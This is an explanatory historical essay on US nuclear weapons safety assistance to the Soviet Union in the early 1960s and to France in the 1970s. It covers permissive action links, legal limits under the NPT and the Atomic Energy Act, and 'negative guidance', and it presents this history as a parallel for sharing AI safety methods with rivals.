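# US nuclear safety assistance to China and Pakistan, and what it shows about sharing safety technology with rivals

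## What nuclear safety assistance is, and why a state might withhold it

Nuclear safety assistance is help that one nuclear-armed state gives another to keep the recipient's weapons from exploding by accident or falling into the wrong hands. It can range from a description of a lock to years of joint engineering. Since the early 1960s the United States has had to decide several times whether to give such help, to countries ranging from an ally to its main enemy. It told the Soviet Union about the locks on its weapons, gave French designers guidance, and built warhead monitoring systems with Russian laboratories. China and Pakistan got simpler things, such as fences, sensors, accounting methods and training. This history is relevant now because the United States and China face a similar choice about methods for making artificial intelligence safe.

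### Accidents and unauthorized use

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, says the aim of all such measures is an "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. Two different things can break the "never" half.

One danger is an accident. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and only one safety mechanism prevented a nuclear explosion in one of the bombs. The other danger is use by someone without the authority to order it. Also around 1961, American inspectors at air bases in Germany and Turkey found aircraft loaded with working American nuclear bombs, with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpits and one eighteen-year-old American sentry standing guard with a carbine. The inspectors worried that a pilot might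 take off with a bomb without orders.

*Safety technology* means devices and procedures that prevent accidental detonation, and *security technology* means those that prevent theft or unauthorized use. The engineering differs because security technology has to work against people who study the device. The code for a lock therefore has to stay secret, whereas the pulse pattern that operates a safety switch in an American warhead is usually unclassified, because secrecy does not help protect against accidents such as lightning strikes.

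### What the measures do

In a nuclear weapon, conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium and must compress it in a precisely planned way. *One-point safety* concerns what happens if a bullet or a fall sets off that explosive at a single point instead. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that this produces a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. One-point safety depends on the whole design, so a state cannot add it later as a separate part.

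*Insensitive high explosive* makes the first step of such an accident less likely, because shock and heat rarely set it off. It is also heavier and bulkier than ordinary high explosive, which is why some American weapons don't use it, according to the Department of Defense. The extra weight and size would be a bigger problem for a country struggling to fit a warhead on a small missile.

An *environmental sensing device* keeps the weapon from arming until it has gone through the conditions of a real launch or drop. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration, which accelerometers can detect. The device protects against accidents and against a thief who has the warhead but no missile.

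Modern American warheads combine such sensing with an electrical barrier around the parts that cause detonation. Energy can pass the barrier only through two switches, called stronglinks. One responds to a signal that a person must enter, the other to the signal of a correct flight path. Tests and analyses give confidence that each stronglink fails in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, so two together meet the required one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), provided that they fail independently. Designers therefore give them different signal patterns. They also add "weaklinks", parts that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail in a fire or crash before the barrier does.

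The main security device is the *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without authorization. Other protections are outside the weapon. Under the *two-person rule*, at least two screened people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. *Material protection, control and accounting* means guarding nuclear material, limiting access to it and keeping records exact enough to show if a kilogram of plutonium is missing. Guarding the material depends largely on sensors detecting an intruder early enough, and barriers delaying the intruder long enough, for armed guards to arrive.

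### How the locks moved inside the weapon

Sandia National Laboratories' *75th History Highlights* (2024) dates the introduction of the permissive action link to 1960. Category A, the first coded switch, followed in 1962. The Department of State's declassified paper *Contemporary Electro-Mechanical Control Systems* describes several later types and shows that artillery shells and demolition charges still had mechanical tumbler locks. An archive catalogue lists the paper as *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), but the paper mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977, so it was probably written a few years later. Open sources disagree on details, and some leave out Category C.

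| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | three to five digits | Blocks a circuit, or access to a part the weapon needs |
| Category A | one code of four digits | Electromechanical switch on missiles; the crew plugs in a portable controller |
| Category B | one code of four digits | For bombs; the crew can operate it from the cockpit |
| Category C | six digits | Too many wrong entries disable the weapon |
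| Category D | six codes of six digits | One transmission can unlock a chosen group of weapons; further codes serve for training or for disabling a weapon |
| Category F | twelve digits | Resembles Category D, with a longer code |

The locks gained longer codes, but the bigger change was in how they were built into the weapon. Designers attached the early locks to a weapon's electrical circuits and soon recognized that a competent technician could wire around them. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California began work on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it was possible. Later designers placed the lock deep inside the warhead. In some weapons they also added a protective skin, and piercing it does irreparable damage. The political scientist Vipin Narang, in the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for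 Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), calls the modern lock integral to the warhead's design. He adds that it is difficult but not impossible to bypass, and that such locks have never been guaranteed to do more than delay use.

This growth meant that sharing a lock would reveal more about the warhead. In 1962, an American official could have explained a Category A switch by saying to put a coded switch in the arming circuit and keep the code somewhere else, without revealing anything about the warhead. To explain why a Category F lock resists tampering, an engineer has to reveal part of the warhead's design, including which parts the lock disables and how they connect to the firing system. That explanation would also help anyone holding a stolen American bomb. The recipient faces another problem, because this kind of lock has to be built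 into the warhead from the start.

A *basic measure* is protection outside the weapon, or protection that one state can pass on as a general idea, such as a fence, a two-person rule or an early coded switch. A *complex measure* is built into the weapon or its monitoring system, and is hard to explain without revealing something about that system. Basic measures can still be useful. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

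Complex measures usually also demand *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people never write down and pass on mainly by working together. An engineer cannot learn from a drawing of a stronglink which tests to trust, or which small change in an assembly line will ruin the part. Specialists from both countries have to spend time together to pass that on, which requires far more trust than handing over a document. This need for trust is central to Jeffrey Ding's explanation of when states share.

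### The case for helping a rival

An accident or a rogue launch in one country can start a war with another, because commanders see an explosion before they learn its cause. The political scientist Scott Sagan gives an American example in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with Kenneth Waltz. In the 1960s the US Strategic Air Command flew B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs over its own early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If one had crashed and a bomb had gone off, the evidence would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack. Nobody at headquarters had thought of this, and the command kept planning such flights for future crises even after a series of crashes ended the routine ones in 1968.

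Sagan expects new nuclear states to run greater risks than the old ones did. Some lack the money and the organizations to build good safety devices. UN inspectors who saw Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought a rifle bullet might set the weapon off. Many new nuclear states built their weapons in secret, which prevents criticism at home and the full-scale tests that help engineers make a design safe. India and Pakistan share a border, so they would have only minutes to respond to a false alarm. Political turmoil also adds to the risk. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired eight hundred kilometers across China, apparently in full knowledge of the risk, because the weapons program needed a visible success.

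Waltz replies that governments have every reason to look after their own weapons, and that even a faction in a civil war would have nobody to aim them at. If he is right, outside help matters much less. Sagan answers that a firefight at a weapons base can cause a detonation that no faction wanted. He concedes that no new nuclear state had suffered a catastrophic accident when he wrote, and attributes this to their not having deployed assembled weapons. The absence of such accidents fits Waltz's view equally well. Still, a state considering assistance does not need to settle the argument, because even a small chance of a nuclear explosion on a tense border is worth some effort to reduce.

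### What help can cost the helper

Safety assistance can look like a reward for building nuclear weapons, because a government considering a bomb may notice that a neighbor defied Washington and then received American technology. Assistance also weakens an argument against building one. Sagan wants American diplomats to remind such governments that nuclear weapons bring a danger of accidents and unauthorized use, but those governments have less reason to worry if the United States will help remove the danger.

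Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the command of nuclear forces, objects that safer weapons may encourage a state to keep them at higher readiness. The usual comparison is with a driver who puts on a seatbelt and then drives faster. A government that doubts its control over its warheads may store them in pieces, far from the missiles. With reliable locks, it may decide that it can assemble the warheads and send them out to the troops. In a hypothetical case, a state keeps ten weapons on alert, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per year, and a new device cuts the chance for each weapon to a fifth of that. If the state then feels safe enough to put sixty on alert, the expected number of disasters rises from 0.010 to 0.012 a year.

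The United States' own experience makes the worry credible. Its armed forces long resisted permissive action links, and accepted them largely because the locks would let them disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. The worry applies to some kinds of help more than to others. A lock may give a state a reason to move its weapons by making it safe to do so, whereas a fence around a depot only protects them where they already are.

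Domestic politics can also discourage a state from helping. An administration that helps a rival with its nuclear weapons may be accused of arming an enemy, and it has little to show in its defense because the public doesn't hear about accidents that were prevented.

Finally, the helper reveals information about its own weapons. To explain frankly why a device is necessary, the United States has to explain how American weapons have failed or might fail. The Department of Defense says openly that not every weapon has every protective feature, but the details of which weapons lack which features are more sensitive, and a rival would very much want them.

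### What the recipient fears

Recipients have their own reasons to refuse assistance. Foreign specialists who help guard a depot learn where it is and how its guards work, and those who advise on a warhead learn how it is built and perhaps what would disable it. Sharing such information is riskier for a state with a small arsenal, which survives mainly because enemies cannot find it, than it would be for the United States.

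A government offered a foreign lock for its nuclear weapons also has good reason to ask whether someone abroad might hold a code that disables them, since American Category D locks accept such codes. Proving that the lock has no hidden function would be very hard, and harder still if the maker will not explain how it works.

Locks also conflict with the "always" half of the rule. A leader who expects the first strike to hit the capital wants the weapons to work even when no order can get through. Sagan recounts that before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein acted on this fear by giving senior officers advance authority to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear attack had hit Baghdad. During the war, an ammunition bunker near Basra exploded with such force that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. An outsider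 would want the weapons locked in this situation, but the leader would probably think a lock could lose him the war.

### Two legal limits

Even a willing American government has to work within two sets of rules. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, bars each nuclear-weapon state that joins from transferring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", including allies. It also bars these states from helping, encouraging or inducing a *non-nuclear-weapon* state "in any way" to build or otherwise acquire such devices, or to gain control over them.

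Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so it remains a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty regardless of the size of its arsenal. The treaty bans helping non-nuclear-weapon states "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, so the ban does not cover help to Russia, France or China. The wording leaves open whether giving Pakistan a fence or a lock would count as such help, which led to the legal dispute over what Washington could offer there.

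The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information, whoever the recipient is. Its central category is *Restricted Data*, which by the definition on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it or formally removed it from the category. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* subchapter forbids any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 of the Act allows. That section, which follows the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* provision, opens four routes:

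- Civilian cooperation, for example on reactors or on health and safety. It may not include data on the design or fabrication of weapons.
- Military cooperation on defense plans, training, the assessment of enemy forces and compatible delivery systems. The partner must be making "substantial and material contributions" to the mutual defense.
- Exchange of weapons data that a partner needs to improve its own weapons. It must contribute to the mutual defense in the same way, and must already have made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons.
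- Since 1994, data necessary for the control of and accounting for weapons material and atomic weapons, for verifying a treaty, or for setting international classification standards. The partner need not be a defense partner. The president must determine that the exchange promotes the security interests of both countries and carries no unreasonable risk.

Every route requires a formal agreement for cooperation. Until 1994, the Act provided no way to give weapon-design data to a rival, however much safer the data might have made the rival's bombs. The 1994 addition clearly covers accounting methods. The text is less clear on whether "control of" atomic weapons includes a lock inside a warhead. These limits don't apply to declassified information, so an American official may tell anyone that coded locks exist and roughly what they do. The Act also has a middle category for data that officials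 have moved out of Restricted Data because ordinary military secrecy protects it well enough. This data, too, may go abroad only under an agreement for cooperation.

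## The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963: sharing the idea of a weapon lock

The Kennedy administration let Soviet leaders know that the United States was putting coded locks on some of its nuclear weapons, and roughly how the locks worked. It never gave them a lock or a drawing of one, and left the engineering to them. Sharing only this general information required no formal agreement under the Atomic Energy Act.

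### How the idea reached Moscow

By 1960 some American strategists saw accidental war as a problem both sides shared. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had so far been more explicit than analysts about how such a war might start. He mentioned hints, some from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his colleagues, that a radar operator might mistake meteors for missiles. He also doubted that either country's screening could keep every disturbed person away from the weapons.

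Officials took up the subject soon after John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. The US State Department's *List of Documents* on arms control includes the record of a top-secret conversation on 21 February about the "safety and stability of nuclear weapons". Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter took part.

The first hint to Moscow was a 1961 article in the *Saturday Evening Post*, written with the Pentagon's help, that described the idea of a weapon lock. The magazine had millions of readers, and any Soviet diplomat in Washington could buy a copy. The locks were still mostly a plan at that point. According to the Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Wiesner sent Kennedy his options for fitting locks to American weapons in Europe only in May 1962, and a crash program followed in June.

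In December 1962, about two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton spoke about the locks at a symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. McNaughton was the Pentagon's general counsel, so a Soviet reader could take his speech, unlike a magazine article, as American policy. His theme was the restraint a country can practice in its own military decisions without waiting for a treaty. Locks fit that theme because a government that puts them on its weapons becomes safer whether or not its rival does the same.

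Americans next discussed the locks with the Soviets in person. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, bring together scientists from rival countries to talk informally about the danger of nuclear war. According to British Pugwash (2025), American and Russian members had provided an unofficial channel between their governments during the Cuban crisis. The eleventh conference took place in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, from 20 to 25 September 1963 (Pugwash, 1963). The administration briefed American academics beforehand, and they raised the subject of locks with the Soviet participants. Soviet scientists could ask questions there, which readers of McNaughton's speech could not, and neither government had to endorse the answers. Americans also discussed the locks with Soviet officials at a meeting in Chicago that year.

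American officials reportedly also shared a film about the two-person rule with the Soviets. It was a different film from *SAC Command Post*, a documentary that the US Air Force made in the same period. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force wanted to answer the doubts that works such as the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962) had raised about its control over nuclear weapons. When officials explained to worried Americans why a rogue officer could not start a war, they were also explaining it to Moscow, which needed much the same reassurance.

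### The argument in Washington

Officials disagreed about whether it was wise to help the Soviets in this way. Those in favor could point to Cuba, where in October 1962 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons on the territory of an excitable ally, more than nine thousand kilometers from Moscow. Americans had no good way to find out who could fire them.

Evidence that emerged after the Cold War suggests that they were right to worry. Mark Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, describes how in September 1962 the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, considered giving the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, advance authority to use tactical nuclear missiles against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defense. Malinovsky's staff drew up the order, but he did not sign it. On 26 October the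 Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded. Pliev cabled Moscow the same day, apparently to ask to move warheads closer to the missiles, and also requested authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refused both requests. The next day Soviet troops shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, although their orders allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. Khrushchev mistakenly believed that Castro had given the command.

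The Soviet procedures still held. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads in Cuba, told Kramer that none of them left storage during the crisis. He had also explained in 1992 that his officers would have needed special codes of their own before anyone could use the weapons. But those codes only gave permission. The weapons had no technical safeguards to stop a group of officers who agreed to ignore the procedures. Kramer thinks such an agreement would have been hard to arrange because it would have required people all along the chain of command.

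Opponents of sharing feared that the Soviet Union would put its missiles on alert more readily if they were safer. This was an early form of the seatbelt argument, and it was a strong one in 1961. According to The American Prospect (1994), the United States had 185 intercontinental missiles that year, while a US intelligence estimate showed only four Soviet ones in place, all on low alert at a single site. A special directorate of the Soviet defense ministry kept nuclear weapons in separate storage, and even the early ballistic missiles stood on duty without their warheads (Podvig 2025). Locks might lead the Soviet Union to end this arrangement, which made a rogue launch difficult and also gave the United States extra warning and a large advantage if war came.

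Later events partly support the opponents' view. Kramer writes that Soviet leaders had considered separate storage a cumbersome but sufficient barrier, and that they stopped relying on it alone after the Cuban crisis. He dates the first electronic safeguards on Soviet strategic missiles to the second half of the 1960s. In those years the Soviet Union also deployed missiles that could be kept ready to launch in underground silos, fueled and with their warheads attached.

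The Soviets faced a much larger American force, and a missile waiting for its warhead is an easy target for a surprise attack. They therefore had good reason to raise their readiness as soon as their engineers made it possible, and it would be a mistake to blame the locks for the change. If the missiles were going on alert anyway, the United States was better off if they had locks. The opponents would have had a stronger case if the Soviet Union had been content with its low readiness and had kept to it only for fear of losing control of its weapons.

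### Why an idea was enough

Schelling remarked that a 12-year-old could grasp the mechanics of the lock. This is nearly true of the early type, a coded switch in the arming circuit, which a person can explain in conversation. Soviet engineers had already built hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, so they did not need American help to make such a switch.

For this reason, weapons engineers from the two countries did not have to meet, and their laboratories had no direct contact until the late 1980s. Keeping the engineers apart also removed most of the usual objections. American speakers could leave out the design of any particular warhead. The Soviets did not have to let foreigners near their weapons, and they had no reason to suspect a hidden function in a lock they had built themselves. Later locks, which were inside the warhead, would have been much harder to share this way.

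Schelling exaggerated, since understanding a lock is much easier than making one that works on a real weapon. The lock must resist a technician who tries to wire around it, but it must never fail in a way that leaves the weapon useless. The code also has to reach the crew when the president orders it, even if the enemy has destroyed part of the communications network. A clever child would probably not think of these problems, which the United States took years to deal with.

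The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), issued in March, gave locks for weapons assigned to NATO the highest priority a government program could have. In August, officials were still waiting to consider a feasibility report before deciding on locks for Minuteman, the new American intercontinental missile, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). So when American academics recommended locks to Soviet scientists in Dubrovnik the following month, the United States had not yet decided whether to put them on its most modern land-based missiles.

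Because the Americans shared only the idea, they could not find out whether the Soviets had built locks, or whether the locks were any good. An American engineer working beside a Soviet one might have noticed a circuit that was easy to bypass, but a lecture in Michigan gave the Americans no chance to inspect Soviet designs.

### Whether the Soviets built locks, and why

Two scholars provide most of the evidence that the Soviet Union adopted such locks. Besides dating the safeguards on strategic missiles, Kramer says that tactical weapons received them in the early or mid-1970s. Stephen Meyer, a political scientist who studied Soviet nuclear operations, also concluded that the Soviets had introduced devices of this kind, based partly on an article by V. F. Tolubko, a senior officer in the Soviet missile forces.

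An article like Tolubko's is weak evidence on its own, because a Soviet general writing for publication would have described his service's missiles as safe whether they were or not. Kramer cites a piece that Tolubko published in the military newspaper *Krasnaya zvezda* on 19 November 1963, eight weeks after the Dubrovnik conference and less than a year after McNaughton's speech. It is not certain that Meyer used the same piece. If he did, Tolubko could have been answering the Americans, but Soviet industry could hardly have designed, tested and installed a new lock in that time. Tolubko would have been describing either a plan or something that Soviet engineers had begun without American prompting.

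Descriptions of the later Soviet and Russian command system fit the conclusion that locks existed. According to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), the leadership can respond to warning of an attack with a "preliminary command" that makes a launch physically possible, "presumably by removing some safety locks". The word "presumably" reflects how little outsiders know about the hardware. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also describes the system as one whose design rules out both accidental and unauthorized launch commands. Such a system might block the launch equipment but leave the warhead itself unlocked, in which case it would stop a missile crew from firing but not a thief who had taken the warhead.

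Adoption was also uneven. Tactical weapons are easier to carry away than strategic ones, but in the last months of the Soviet Union, Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for thirty years, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the country's 15,000 tactical weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks than its strategic weapons.

It is much harder to show that the American hints caused any of this. Kramer attributes the Soviet interest in technical safeguards to what Moscow learned from the Cuban crisis, and he doesn't mention the hints. That omission proves little, since his subject was the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, and he warned that the most important documents were in Moscow archives where research was still very difficult. But the crisis would have been enough to show Khrushchev that control could fail, even without McNaughton's hints.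 An ally had called for nuclear war, a general had asked for more freedom with his warheads, and troops had shot down an American plane against their orders.

The order in which the Soviets installed the devices also suggests that they were solving their own problem rather than copying the American program. The United States began with its weapons in Europe, many of which were in the hands of allied forces, and hesitated to install the devices on its missiles at home. The Soviets began with strategic missiles and reached tactical weapons several years later. The difference makes sense given how each country treated its allies. Soviet troops alone guarded the warheads in Eastern Europe, and Kramer quotes a senior East European officer who recalled that nobody from his side was allowed into the storage sites. Moscow therefore had less need for a lock to keep allied soldiers from using the weapons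 than for one on a missile that was about to stand on constant alert with its warhead attached.

The hints may still have helped in a smaller way, by giving Soviet officials who wanted locks an argument to use against their own generals. Armed forces tend to dislike locks, which can fail at the worst moment and which imply that officers need watching. An official could now reply that the Americans, who had the larger arsenal and the same worries about reliability, had decided to install them. The United States gave up almost nothing by supplying this argument, but only Soviet records from those years could confirm that anyone in Moscow used it.

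## France in the 1970s: guidance without designs

Negative guidance helps another country's engineers without giving them a design. They describe an approach, and the helper tells them whether it is on the right track. France, a US ally that had tested its own bomb in 1960, asked the United States for such help in 1973. It wanted better warheads with fewer false starts, and a general idea like the one the Soviets had received about locks would not have been enough.

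### The safety talks

For most of the 1960s Washington refused to help the French program. In *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (2011), the historian William Burr quotes a letter in which President Kennedy warned the British prime minister that such help would make the Germans more likely to want nuclear weapons. In 1966 France left NATO's military command, and relations got worse. But President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought that a more effective French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union.

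In March 1971 Nixon approved modest help to make France's existing missiles more reliable, along with talks on the safety of nuclear weapons. Burr's longer Wilson Center study, *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, shows that officials fought over the missile aid but much less over safety. They also expected to learn something about the French arsenal from the safety talks.

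In November 1971, Secretary of State William Rogers sent the Paris embassy a letter from John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, to Jean Blancard, who ran French armaments (*Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, 1971). The letter described the procedures and systems that the two sides could discuss. It excluded Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, the middle category that ordinary military secrecy protects. According to the Wilson Center, Americans could explain the principles of permissive action links but not the details. American academics had told Soviet scientists roughly as much about these locks eight years earlier.

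The rule was hard to follow because Formerly Restricted Data includes information about how the United States stores its weapons and keeps them safe. Read strictly, the rule excluded much of what the talks were supposed to cover. Burr thinks a December 1971 document left a loophole for some of the details.

The talks began in June 1972. The State Department's Ronald Spiers (1973) reported in *Memorandum from Ronald I Spiers to the Deputy Secretary of Defense* that the American team was impressed to find French safety practice on a par with its own. Early in 1973, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that staying within the guidance had caused no substantial problems at two conferences. This was an easy test of the guidance, since the French had little to learn about safety and wanted other things more. A year later, according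 to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, General John Wickham, a Pentagon aide, noted that French political leaders did not consider the safety program particularly valuable.

### From safety to missiles and warheads

The French got more of what they wanted from the missile program. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 31 August 1973, Foster lists problems that American advice had helped with. French technicians had needed help bonding propellant to missile casings, and drifting gyroscopes could have forced submarines to surface. The list included one safety problem, the accidental launch of a missile inside a submarine, which Foster thought had gone away.

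The 1971 agreement covered only missiles that France already had. In March 1973 Nixon extended the help to protecting missiles against the effects of nuclear explosions and to intelligence on Soviet missile defenses. That July the French defense minister, Robert Galley, came secretly to the White House and asked for the technology of Poseidon, the newest American submarine missile. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), he suggested changing one word of the agreement so that it would cover systems "in project" instead of "existing" ones. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford authorized help with missiles that carry several warheads, as long as it did not enable France to aim the warheads at separate targets. He also allowed the sharing of basic knowledge about materials relevant to weapons design, but still no Restricted Data.

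Much of this had little to do with safety. Kissinger talked privately of using the French to break up European unity and of giving them only "tidbits" for the time being, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 17 August 1973. In 1976, the Pentagon official Eugene McAuliffe recalled that the American embassy in Paris had first proposed the program as leverage to bring France back toward NATO (*Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs (McAuliffe)*).

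The safety talks became part of this bargaining. In March 1974, after quarrels over the Middle East and energy, the Pentagon planned to freeze or slow the safety program as well as the missile program, even though a French nuclear accident would have been just as dangerous as before.

### How negative guidance was supposed to work

The French most wanted advice on the trigger, the part of a hydrogen bomb that explodes first and sets off the rest. Galley told Kissinger in July 1973 that guidelines would help even if the Americans could not give him technology. General Vernon Walters, who was interpreting, put this as "Show us the deadends." Galley then explained that the French might have five ways of solving a problem, and after they consulted the Americans, somebody would tell them that one was wrong. In August Kissinger compared this procedure to a seminar.

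The recipient must first develop its own approaches and describe them to the helper, along with its test results. The helper's specialists compare them with what they know from their own program and say whether an approach is wrong, too complicated or promising. They don't give their reasons or reveal their own solution, and the recipient still does the engineering.

Suppose French engineers want a casing to protect a safety switch from fire. They describe a metal version, a ceramic one and a layered one, and admit that the metal one failed its last test. The American visitor advises them to drop the ceramic casing, says the layered one can work but will be hard to make, and says nothing more.

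The French still do not know what an American casing is made of, or whether American weapons have one. But they can guess that someone in the United States tried ceramic and abandoned it, and they know which version is worth funding. The American has learned more. He has seen three French designs, and he knows that French weapons probably have no working casing yet.

Galley accepted this imbalance. At a meeting with Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in September 1973, he offered to present all of France's atomic data in return for "negative advice". As of 2011, Burr had found no record of the meeting, but one is attached to *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1973), a note to Kissinger from his deputy, Brent Scowcroft.

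The French also planned to hide the source of the advice from their own engineers. Blancard explained that if a technician saw three possible ways to build something, a trusted colleague could say which one he wanted. The technician would have no chance to ask why the other two were bad, so he would receive a correct decision but little of the tacit knowledge behind it.

### What Ullman disclosed and what the documents changed

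The program became public in May 1989, when the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*. He had interviewed more than a hundred former officials. They told him that France's nuclear force was not entirely homegrown, and that American officials had used negative guidance to get around the atomic energy laws. The French Defense Ministry confirmed the technical help but insisted France's deterrent was still independent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

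Documents declassified since then support Ullman's outline but correct some details. His sources dated the start of the help to 1973, but the French had asked for help with missiles in December 1969, and Nixon had decided in February 1970 to be forthcoming. His sources also considered the French program highly sophisticated, but Foster, who had worked with it, told Kissinger it was the worst in the world and China's was the best.

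The documents show that France asked for negative guidance and that Kissinger and Schlesinger were willing to consider it, but Burr could not find out when the Americans began to give it. In March 1974 the Pentagon's John Walsh reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director* that nobody had acted on any of six new proposals for cooperation, including negative guidance. In November 1975 Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told a French official that Washington had not authorized help with the trigger because such help conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

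The evidence that Americans gave such guidance therefore comes mainly from Ullman's interviews. His sources thought the cooperation was probably most intense under President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, after the period Burr's documents cover. They also admitted that nobody could be sure what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch. French law keeps the French records closed.

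### Respecting the Atomic Energy Act or evading it

Kissinger believed that the United States could criticize French designs without Congress's consent, apparently because it would not be transferring design information. Schlesinger was more cautious, telling Galley that the United States could "probably" give negative guidance without running into the legal issue, but that it was a delicate matter. Scowcroft reported that the Defense Department was worried about proceeding without a formal presidential determination.

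The worried officials seem to have read the law correctly. Information on weapon design remains Restricted Data even when it is given in one word. An American who tells a French designer that a certain kind of trigger fails, and who knows this from a secret test, has passed on a fact about weapon design. He would have a better defense if his answer rested only on unclassified physics and the data the French had shown him.

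The administration could have tried to use the Act's provision for sharing weapons data with an ally that contributes to the mutual defense. Kissinger told Galley that France was in theory as eligible as Britain. But France had left NATO's military command, which made its contribution harder to argue for, and Kissinger expected considerable resistance in Congress. He wanted to stay within limits that did not require him to submit anything to Congress. The administration had, however, consulted Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy before the safety talks.

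Ullman wrote that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that the George H. W. Bush administration denied this and cited a 1961 agreement with France, which the two governments had expanded in 1985. The administration said the 1961 agreement covered training, military planning, protection against nuclear effects and the operation of delivery systems, and that the 1985 amendment added the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities. Ullman conceded that most of the exchanges had avoided weapon design, and the amended agreement could cover the safety talks and much of the missile help. It does not obviously cover advice on a trigger. If Americans gave that advice without a presidential determination, they evaded the Act and probably broke it.

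### How much a yes or a no gives away

Each yes-or-no answer can halve a list of equally likely possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). But the people asking have to write the list, and a team that has never built a warhead may leave the right design off it.

The number of documents handed over is a poor measure of this kind of assistance, because a capable team can gain a great deal from very few answers. Suppose a design requires ten decisions, each between two approaches that look equally good, and each wrong decision leads to one failed test. Without help, the team should expect five failed tests. Ten short answers would prevent all five, without any drawing or measurement changing hands. In September 1973, Galley's first priority was advice on choosing among three approaches to the trigger, and Scowcroft understood that this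 help would save France the most time and money.

The recipient also learns something about the Americans from their answers. A quick "no" suggests that the Americans once made the same mistake. If they comment on two options but refuse to discuss a third, the recipient may suspect that the third resembles something in an American weapon. The Americans can reduce this risk by deciding which subjects to exclude before they know what the recipient will propose.

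### When the partner is not trusted

Kissinger's talk of "tidbits" shows that even the French could not take American goodwill for granted. But neither country expected to fight the other, which made it much easier for France to describe its weapons. At the August meeting, Kissinger told Galley that 38 Soviet missiles could destroy France's land-based force with 95 percent probability unless France had warning. An ally can discuss such weaknesses with American experts to fix them, but a rival would have to assume that those experts might help plan an attack on its forces.

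A rival would also have trouble knowing whether the advice was honest. If the Americans falsely called an approach promising, the recipient would find out by testing it. But if they falsely called a good approach a dead end, the recipient would probably drop it and never learn the truth, because the advice was meant to spare it the test. A rival could also deceive the Americans by describing a design it had no intention of building, just to learn something about American weapons from their reaction.

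Both problems are smaller when the subject is safety. The United States would have little reason to sabotage a device that prevents an accidental explosion, because such an explosion might start a war. The recipient could also check what it was told about a fire-resistant casing by burning one, which costs far less than a nuclear test. With a rival, negative guidance is therefore most promising for parts that the rival's engineers can describe and test separately from the warhead. American scientists later used the method with Russian colleagues. It is least promising for a lock deep inside a warhead, because the rival would have to describe the warhead before anyone could comment on the lock.

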